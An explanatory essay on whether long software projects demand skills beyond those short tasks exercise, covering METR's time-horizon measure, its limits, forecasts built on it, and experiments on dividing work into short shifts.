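# Whether long projects require skills that short tasks do not

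## Tasks, projects and time horizons

AI agents now finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, and forecasters extrapolate from these results to projects that would take a person months. That extrapolation is safer if a long project is only many short tasks done in a sensible order. If long projects also require abilities that short tasks do not, success on short tasks is weaker evidence than it seems of how agents will do on long projects.

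A project here means work that takes weeks or more, whose parts depend on one another and whose goal may change along the way. A programmer who spends an hour fixing a failing test is doing a short task. Someone else wrote the test, the fault is somewhere in existing code, and the job is over when the test passes. A person who leads a software product to launch over a year has to decide what the product includes and leaves out (scoping), choose what the team builds first, change the plan when early users dislike what they see, and decide when the product is good enough to release. Much of the year still goes on jobs like fixing the test, and the dispute is about whether the rest of the work requires skills that those jobs do not.

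An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, receives the result and issues the next one. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions and controls when the model runs again. An agent working on the failing test might open the file, edit a line, run the test, get an error and try something else without a person stepping in.

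### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take to do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

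"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" covers 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from a collection named HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven, from a set named RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one 56-minute task, a programmer works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. In one eight-hour task, a programmer rewrites a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

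Then they timed people. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts (METR's word is baselines), which came to 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had no timings and used their own estimates. Agents attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. The last step fits a curve to those results:

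p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent, the fit estimates h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, so p is σ(0), or 50%.

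OpenAI's o3, a model of April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Set β to 1 for easy arithmetic and use natural logarithms. For a task of 27.5 minutes, a quarter of the horizon, log h − log t is log 4, or 1.386, and σ(1.386) is 0.80, so the agent should succeed four times in five. At 440 minutes, four times the horizon, the sign flips and the chance drops to 20%. At 167 hours, a working month, the formula gives about 1%. With β at 1, then, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is near what Kwa and colleagues found: their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. (Whether success really falls along this curve on long tasks is a dispute of its own, about how errors accumulate.)

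An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

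METR also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as when a programmer debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The longest tasks in METR's suite therefore have some of the dependence between parts that marks a project, but their goals do not change during the work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check.

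An agent's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time the agent can work alone, and in January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors to correct this and other misreadings. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might take only an hour or two on a task that takes a person eight. Running unattended for a week therefore doesn't show that an agent has a one-week horizon.

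The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to someone who knows the code. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

### Where measurement stands at the end of 2026

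METR has been running short of long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Fewer than 31 tasks take 16 hours or more, because the 31 include the RE-Bench problems, which take eight hours.

Agents almost immediately reached the range where tasks are scarce. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, came out in February with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and METR has more often guessed their human times than measured them. In March, METR (2026) reported that the results were growing more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting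 one modelling mistake had just lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one additional task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. That seems too strong for the full record of time horizons, which runs from two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours, but it has some merit at the top of the range, where the estimate depends on a few tasks.

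Since the 16-hour notice, METR has published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 16-hour notice therefore applies to the older suite. How far the new tasks raise the ceiling depends partly on how accurate the time estimates are, and checking an estimate for a very long task means paying several people to do it.

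The models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is a short task, so project length may not fully explain these results. If the weakness is judgement, it can affect short tasks too.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower than METR's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded in October at an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that need four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR's formula, applied to the October rates with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, as agents succeeded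 at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% in launching them.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the 80% level instead. He estimated horizons of about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap must arise because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and a specialist in the particular field is much quicker. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers. Even that ratio leaves a factor of about two unexplained, and the smallest ratio they found leaves a factor of seven or eight. Real work also has vaguer goals and weaker feedback than METR's tasks, which could explain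 some or all of the rest.

### From hours to a month

The question matters more because forecasters extrapolate beyond the range of the tasks, as the 2025 paper itself did. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They extrapolated this trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. The introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, while the discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date as far forward as early 2027.

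The target of 167 hours, about a month of work, is 91 times o3's time horizon of 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings. It is also more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite, so the study had no record of an agent attempting a month-long task or of how long a person takes to do one. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether it holds on real work, and their range of dates accounts for neither.

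Extrapolating in a straight line across that distance also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever human time is multiplied by the same factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose at a near-constant rate elsewhere. The increase in difficulty from three minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. Because the rate changed within the measured range, it may change again outside it, so longer tasks could be harder or easier than a straight line predicts.

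Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for choosing a one-month horizon. First, they cite an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for the task would also surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to pick up the context of a workplace as an employee does. They add that a system with a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as the general system Ngo describes. This distinction matters because a well-specified coding task that takes a month of work (167 hours) may not be a project in the full sense that founding a startup is.

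METR's January note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because all of METR's tasks at that point were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. None of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so the measurements could not distinguish between the two. This ambiguity also affects forecasts based on the horizon. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing a single parameter for how fast horizon growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and according to the note, there is little data on that parameter.

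Critics object more strongly to what the tasks leave out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of jobs lasting a day or two gives a skewed picture, since a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects that last months or years. Both are right that the tasks omit such work, but neither shows that agents would fail at it. An agent good enough at the rest might also manage the omitted work.

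There are two views on that possibility. On the separate-skills view, long projects need abilities that short tasks do not exercise and that competence at short tasks does not bring. On the general-competence view, an agent that is good enough at shorter tasks will also have the abilities long projects need. An early observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) was that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Either view could explain this, since the cause could be a missing ability or small weaknesses that add up. Both are also compatible with horizons continuing to double. They differ on whether an agent with a 167-hour horizon could lead the product to launch or only finish a coding job that takes a month.

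## What it means for a skill to be separate

People can mean at least four things when they say that an ability long projects need, such as deciding what to leave out, is a separate skill, and evidence for one meaning can be poor evidence for another. For example, if an agent finishes the month-long coding job but then leads the product launch badly, that suggests leading a launch takes a separate skill, but it may not show in which sense the skill is separate.

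- *Exercise*: short tasks never call for the ability. The test is to look for a short task that a worker without the ability would fail.
- *Dissociation*: some people or models are strong at short tasks and lack the ability. One clear case is enough, which is why psychologists take an interest in patients who lose one ability to a brain injury and keep another.
- *Statistical independence*: across many people or models, scores on short tasks do not predict scores on the ability. The test needs a large sample and a correlation near zero, and in practice the claim comes in degrees.
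- *Transfer*: training on short tasks does not improve the ability. The test is an experiment in which one group trains on short tasks, a comparable group does not, and both then attempt something that needs the ability.

The separate-skills view is correct only if the exercise and transfer claims are both true. Dissociation and independence matter mainly as evidence, and either can be misleading.

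### How the four come apart

A programmer may spend ten years fixing failing tests without ever deciding what a product should include. She may still learn from that work which designs keep breaking, and so decide well when someone asks her to. In that case, the exercise claim is true of that decision, but the transfer claim is false.

Abilities that have little to do with task length can also dissociate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. But a task of a few minutes can require using a screen, so the exercise claim is false here, and the gap is not evidence that long projects require special skills.

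Among a thousand programmers, those who are better at fixing bugs may also tend to be better at leading projects, even if a few dozen fix bugs very well but cannot plan a week ahead. The two skills would then be dissociable but not independent. Some of those few dozen may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to skill. METR (2026) left failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons irrelevant to the task. A single failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks an ability.

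Correlations across AI models are harder to interpret than correlations across people. If developers train each new model on more short coding tasks and more long planning exercises, both scores will rise from one model to the next and correlate strongly, even if training on one kind of task doesn't improve performance on the other. A high correlation would therefore be evidence against independence, but not evidence for or against transfer.

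METR's own data cannot settle whether project skills vary independently, since its tasks hardly call for scoping or for changing a goal. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a model's time horizon may add little information beyond its accuracy on the benchmark. This would be expected if a single general ability determined success at every task length, but also if all the relevant abilities had improved together. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute reports unexplained blocks in the correlations between models, meaning groups of models whose results resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. When he treated a long task as a sequence of steps, his fit captured the pattern between models, but the pattern between tasks remains an open question.

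### When long work needs more of the same skill

The strict claim that short tasks do not exercise the skills long projects require looks hard to defend for most of the abilities people have in mind. Writing a one-page summary, for example, requires deciding what to leave out. A ten-minute reply to an annoyed client involves working with another person, which METR's tasks omit. The claim is more plausible about the tasks in a particular benchmark than about short tasks in general.

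The remaining, intermediate possibility is that people and agents use the same skill for tasks of every length, but long projects need far more of it. A weakness that doesn't show in short tasks would then decide whether a long project succeeds.

Suppose that one hour-long task in 50 requires an agent to notice that its instructions rest on a mistake, and that the agent notices 60% of the time. It will fail 0.8% of hour-long tasks for this reason, which nobody would spot in its results. A month of work, at 167 hours, contains 3.3 such moments at the same rate. If missing any one of them ruins the project, the agent's chance of getting past all of them is 0.6 to the power 3.3, or about 18%. (Real projects are more forgiving, because people often catch a mistake later.)

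A long project can also require more of a skill that short tasks already use. An agent that can keep 30 decisions consistent will have no trouble with tasks that involve five, but will fail at a project that involves 400. An agent that can keep 3,000 consistent will score the same as the first on the short tasks.

Tests of dissociation and independence would then seem to show a separate skill, because agents with equal scores on short tasks would differ widely on projects. Training on short tasks might help for a while, but an agent that already passes nearly all of them has little left to learn from them. The separate-skills view would be strictly false, but forecasters who extrapolate from short tasks could still be badly wrong. The general-competence view could still be true, but "good enough at shorter tasks" would have to mean better than most short tests can detect.

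### Three hard cases

Unlike a single arithmetic question, a test of a hundred requires the candidate to keep up a pace, and they may need to skip a hard question and come back to it. By the exercise definition, pacing is a separate skill, yet hardly anyone would call the test a project. Failing to get a perfect score also does not imply that an ability is missing, since someone who gets 99% of single questions right has only a 37% chance of getting all hundred right. The test is easy to divide, like the thousand maths problems that METR does not count as one long task. If a hundred copies of a model take one question each, none of them needs to pace itself. The exercise definition is therefore too easy to satisfy unless it also requires that the skill still be necessary after the work has been divided as far as possible.

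A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture is harder to classify. As with an hour-long problem on a student's exercise sheet, no client changes the requirements, and a proof is either valid or not. But the student knows that a solution exists and that last week's lectures probably contain the method. The mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, and has to decide in month four whether to drop an approach that has produced nothing. If the approach fails for good, she may settle for a weaker theorem, so the goal can change without a client. These differences favour the separate-skills view. However, a stronger mathematician might see the proof in a week, in which case she needed much of the year only because she was weaker at mathematics.

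Even if one year-long project did require a special ability, other year-long projects might require a different one. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was in any coherent sense three-fifths as hard. The essay expresses doubt that units of time can measure every kind of difficulty. That seems right, and it is a problem for both views. There may be no single set of abilities that all long projects need, so an agent could have the abilities needed to work on a conjecture but not those needed for an expedition.

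The last case is a project that passes each day to a new worker who has only written notes. Some agents already work in a similar way. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so a long job runs over many sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to engineers working in shifts, each with no memory of the previous shift. According to an account from AI Engineer, the first session turns a request, such as building a clone of the messaging program Slack, into notes that contain a list of features, a progress file and a record of which features pass their tests. Each later session starts by reading the progress file. The team keeps the feature list in JSON, a data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

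If such a relay finishes the project, no worker has sustained more than a day's work. But the first worker still had to decide what the product would include, and a worker on day 60 who suspects that one of those decisions was wrong needs to know the reason for it. Every worker therefore has to write notes that a stranger can use. Writing them might take only 20 minutes, which makes it a short task. But in most short tests nobody reads the notes afterwards, so bad notes don't lower the agent's score and the test doesn't measure the ability to write good ones. A short test could measure it by stopping one agent halfway and scoring the agent that takes over.

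### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists five possible causes of failure, drawing on a researcher's experience at METR. The researcher wrote it very quickly and ran no new experiments, so these are hypotheses to test.

The author separates how the weakness arose from how it operates during a run. Its origin seems fairly clear. Developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed computing budget covers more of them. But this doesn't explain what goes wrong in the sixth hour of a run. Someone who learned to drive only on empty roads will probably do badly in traffic, but knowing how he learned doesn't tell us whether he will forget his mirrors or panic. The origin matters for the transfer claim, because an imbalance in training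 would do little harm if practice on short tasks improved long work just as much as practice on long ones. The five hypotheses are about the run itself, which one has to examine to find out which ability, if any, is missing.

*Random failures* could explain why agents do worse on longer tasks without any missing ability. Longer tasks take more steps, and an agent has a small chance of failing at each. Toby Ord proposed a version of this in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, where failing any one subtask fails the whole task. The post describes random failure as definitely part of the explanation, but warns against assuming a constant hazard (the same chance of a fatal error in each unit of time), because the measured failure rate falls as a task goes on. A simple version also cannot explain why horizons differ between fields. This hypothesis supports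 the general-competence view, since an agent that makes fewer slips will get further without learning anything new.

Models may instead lack *narrow expertise*. Many of METR's long tasks, perhaps because they do not split easily, are problems in cryptography or machine learning that require know-how that is hard to find through a web search. The author thinks this is unlikely to explain METR's results, since models seem to know those fields well, but that it could explain much of their failure on large tasks elsewhere. This explanation gives little support to the separate-skills view, because a ten-minute cryptography question can require the same know-how. It does suggest checking whether an agent knew the subject before blaming its planning for a failed project.

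*Drift* is harder to classify. As a run goes on, the model reads more and more of its own output, which its training on much shorter tasks did not prepare it for. If that output contains mistakes, the model may make more, just as text by a careless author tends to continue carelessly. One reader of the post wondered whether training ever rewards a model for noticing and correcting its own mistake. Short runs end before much of this can happen, so the exercise claim may well be true of the ability to stay on course. But a scaffold that starts a fresh session with clean notes might remove much of the problem without changing the model. Drift also has little to do with scoping or setting priorities, so it supports at most a narrow version of the separate-skills view.

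*Judgement and taste* come closer to being separate skills. In the post's examples, a one-minute task is a ten-line function and a 15-minute task is a simple bug fix, both easy to score. An eight-hour task probably involves a lot of design, and a month-long one may involve talking to a client or writing code that other people can maintain. The author thinks models have less taste than people who can execute work equally well. But a short task, such as scoring a philosophical argument, can require taste too. If models have this weakness at every task length and long work only exposes it, the hypothesis fits the intermediate possibility better than the separate-skills view.

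The strongest candidate for a separate skill is managing time and resources, which the author considers neglected. An agent can write a simple function in one go, but to get the best result from a machine-learning experiment in eight hours, it has to divide the remaining time and computing power between approaches. Models often persist with an approach that is failing, and they are poor at estimating how long their own work takes. Readers of the post proposed two related abilities, dividing a problem into subgoals and managing the context window by taking notes. One reader argued that models have no pressure to learn note-taking because training runs fit inside a single window.

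Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Short tasks rarely bring a model near that limit, so they would not have revealed this weakness. Anthropic's engineers changed the scaffold to clear the window and start afresh, but Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this example to show that assumptions about a model's limits can become outdated. The example supports the general-competence view if general improvement removed the weakness, but it supports the other view if training on long sessions did.

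## The argument that long projects break down into shorter tasks

People rarely do a long project in one piece. They divide it, do the parts and fit the results together, and an agent or a group of agents might do the same. If so, competence at short tasks could be enough for long projects, as the general-competence view holds. The argument runs:

1. Work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer.
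2. The parts are short enough to fall within an agent's time horizon.
3. Dividing the work and rejoining the parts takes only skills that the agent already has.
4. So once an agent's horizon passes a certain length, projects of any length are within its reach.

The conclusion is stronger than a forecast that horizons will keep doubling, because it implies a threshold after which length stops mattering. The argument also requires that the agent be able to divide a project into tasks, since an agent might be able to do every job in a product launch without knowing which jobs the launch consists of.

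### From a one-hour bug to a product that takes years

Cotra made this case in the March 2026 post where she discussed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Her first example is an hour spent debugging one failing test. Having one person write a print statement and another read the error message would go badly, because each step depends on everything before it and on the exact state of the code. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but its parts still depend on each other, as the game's rules do on how the graphics work. One person working for a day would probably still finish it fastest.

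In a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the panel for managing stock, and even someone working alone may benefit from writing a design document and a list of what remains. Work that takes several person-years can and should nearly always be split into milestones and divided among several people. Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". She concludes that very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long, though she allows that a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be an exception.

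In the extreme version of Cotra's argument, agents that can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours could make continuous progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their time dividing up the current goal, other agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole. Cotra guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of 2026, and that they had already passed 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs such as writing a C compiler. But doing tasks of a given length consistently is a stricter condition than having a 50% horizon of that length. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

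Cotra doubts that the extreme version would fully work, because even in teams that track their work carefully, people benefit a lot from a sense of the bigger picture that no list of tickets captures. She says it might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this sense to carry it out. The writer Steve Newman has a more basic objection, that a project is more than its tasks. Cotra still thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheaper and more patient than people and can do far more documentation and tracking than human teams do. People were already experimenting with scaffolds for teams of agents when she wrote.

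If long work divides well, the hours one person would need may overstate how difficult it is. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would take. A bug that takes one person an hour also takes a team an hour, so the two measures agree for short tasks. They have stayed close across METR's suite but could soon diverge. A product that occupies 20 people for a year represents 20 years of one person's labour but only one year of team time. If team time is the better guide to difficulty, an agent that improves steadily will show a sudden acceleration on METR's existing measure, and Cotra thought this would start at about the time of her post. However, team time measures how hard a project is for people who already know how to divide work and coordinate, and agents may not have those skills.

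### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls human intelligence "horizon-agnostic" in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor one can write neither. People usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, whereas the scores of the agents METR tested levelled off. The group's example is Claude playing a Pokémon game, where it spent hours in levels that a person could finish in minutes, often seeming to forget where it was or repeating what it had already done.

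By METR's formal definition, people's measured time horizon is only about an hour. The AI Futures Project attributes this to people giving up, since few would spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. That seems right, but it means the claim about human intelligence rests on everyday observation rather than METR's data.

According to the group, people manage long projects through planning, memory, organisation and a few "meta-skills", such as learning new skills and working out which one to use. With these abilities, they can treat a big project as a series of smaller goals. Mark Zuckerberg took 20 years to build Facebook, but he worked on one stage at a time, first programming the website and later raising money and hiring, and never needed a special skill for 20-year plans. An agent with the same abilities should need little further improvement to handle longer projects. The group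 therefore expects going from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon to require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, even though the horizon grows by a similar factor in both cases.

This differs from Cotra's argument. If short tasks do not exercise the meta-skills, the separate-skills view could be correct until agents acquire those skills, after which a project's length would stop mattering. A sudden acceleration in horizons would fit that account as well as it fits the general-competence view.

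Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, put numbers on the idea for *AI 2027*. Leaving aside any help from AI in doing AI research, Lifland gave a 45% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially and Jurkovic gave 40%. In their model of this case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their central estimate for the current doubling time was 4.5 months, and adding up all the later doublings gives a finite total:

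4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

If doubling times keep shrinking, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The assumption that they shrink matters most at long lengths. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon reaches one working month after about 42 months and ten working years after about 73. With shrinking doubling times, it reaches those lengths after 28 and 37 months. The step from one month to ten years therefore takes 31 months with a steady doubling time and nine with shrinking ones.

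Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons for taking the possibility of accelerating growth seriously. Horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, twice the long-run rate, though that figure rested on few data points. And for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to add less difficulty than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They were unsure that the second reason applies to AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that the chance of accelerating growth starts lower and rises as horizons get longer.

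Another argument comes from the definition of a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, with a success rate of at least X%, would have an infinite X% horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend in horizons must be faster than exponential. An infinite horizon here means only that no human task is long enough to bring the success rate below X%, which doesn't require an infinite machine. This answers a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who objected that even a superintelligence would be a finite system with a finite horizon. However, the argument doesn't show when growth would speed up or whether it will. Someone who expects exponential growth to continue can accept the definition and conclude that nobody will build such a system on the current path.

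There is little direct evidence of acceleration. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, acceleration is already well under way for software tasks that are well specified and easy to check. But in Fithian's re-analysis of METR's tasks, difficulty rose at a near-constant rate as tasks lengthened beyond 30 minutes of human time. If difficulty does level off, it must do so mostly for tasks longer than those he had data for.

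Forecasters have responded differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its author did not endorse making the forecast depend so heavily on how fast horizon growth accelerates.

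### Whether the parts are within reach

Employers often use a week-long work trial to choose someone for a job that will last years, apparently because success in the trial predicts success in the job. If the same were true of agents, one that could do a week's work would be a good candidate for a year-long project. But agents can already pass the work trials for many more jobs than they can do. Their high scores on short IQ tests also poorly predict how useful they are at work.

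The trial works for people because those who have the abilities it tests tend to have others it doesn't test. Someone who writes good code for a week can usually also remember a conversation from last month and ask a colleague when the instructions make no sense. Agents acquire their abilities differently, so success at the same trial may predict less about them. This is an objection to using people as a guide to agents, but it isn't strong evidence that agents would fail to combine the parts of a project, because an agent that passes the trial might be unable to do even one ordinary week of the job.

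METR's day-long tasks look more like work-trial exercises than like an ordinary day at work. The parts of a real project are ordinary work, so an agent with an 80-hour horizon on METR's tasks may not be able to do an 80-hour part of a project. An agent that could do any real week of work might well be able to complete a long project one week at a time, but by then its horizon on METR's tasks could be several months.

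Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate the size of this difference. They estimated that an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real work to match the best engineer at a leading AI company on any coding task. Lifland thought this corresponded to about ten years on METR's kind of task, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. Their central estimates in the same forecast therefore differed by a factor of 80, which suggests that no one knows much about how to convert one kind of horizon into the other.

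In a second model, they allowed for the possibility that a long horizon would not be enough. They imagined agents that could do month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests, then asked how much more progress the agents would need to work without the tests and from only a vague description of the goal. At the 2024 rate of AI progress, Lifland estimated that this would take six months, Jurkovic three, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch about 18. Handling several connected projects added only one or two months. Lifland's reason for expecting a fairly small gap was close to the general-competence view. He thought many parts of a long project would already have required similar skills. However, he had also repeatedly seen faster progress than he expected on benchmark tasks that divide neatly, with less effect on real work than he would have predicted.

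Reliability is a further problem. An agent with a 50% horizon of two weeks fails at about half of a project's two-week parts. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to check for. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work agents can take over. A person may have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures are likely to be more complex and take longer to fix.

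### Illustration: an agent with an 80-hour horizon

Cotra's guess that planning a six-month project could take two months allows a rough check of the supposed threshold. If a clean plan always takes a third as long as the project, and one agent has to make the whole plan, then an agent with an 80-hour horizon can plan a project of up to 240 hours, or about six weeks. A six-month project takes about 1,000 hours, so planning it would take about 333 hours, and the agent could not make the plan even if it could easily do every part of the project.

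A longer horizon helps, but no horizon is long enough for projects of every length. An agent with a 333-hour horizon can plan the six-month project, but a two-year project takes 1,333 hours to plan. Dividing the work triples the length of project that an agent can handle, whatever its horizon. At the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found, a factor of three equals about 11 months of progress. If planning took only a tenth as long as the project, the 80-hour agent could handle projects of up to 800 hours, but not longer ones.

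The result changes if planning can itself be divided. Suppose that planning any piece of planning also takes a third as long as the piece. The 333-hour plan then needs 111 hours of planning, which needs another 37 hours, and the agent can do a 37-hour task. Together the three rounds take 481 hours, a little under half the length of the project. A ten-year project of 20,000 hours needs six rounds, but the extra work stays below half the length of any project, because a third plus a ninth plus a 27th and so on never adds up to more than a half. In this case there really is a threshold. An extra 50% of work would also matter little if agents are much cheaper than people.

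Whether all long work divides easily therefore depends on whether the 333 hours of planning do. Planning is where the team decides what the parts are and how they fit together. In the online shop, the person planning the checkout has to know when the stock panel will reserve an item, and the person planning the stock panel has to know when the checkout takes payment. The work of building the two may divide well, but planning them is more like writing the browser game, where each part keeps affecting the other. The 37 hours of planning at the top also come first, when the agent knows least about the project, and a mistake there can affect every later part.

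### Experiments with very short shifts

Before agents could do much mental work, researchers studied how to divide it, under the name factored cognition. The hypothesis is that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained parts, which someone can do without knowing what the whole is for. Most teams don't face this restriction. For example, the people who design an electric car's battery know that they are working on a car.

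*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an experiment in which programmers worked in relay. Goldhaber ran it in the autumn of 2018 with input from Evans and the research organisation Ought. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed a shared document of notes and the code so far to someone new to the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four.

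The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a single faulty line of code that remained in the program to the end. Finding the fault required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult in a ten-minute turn. Another group came within 0.00000001 of the right answer. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left them a task they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

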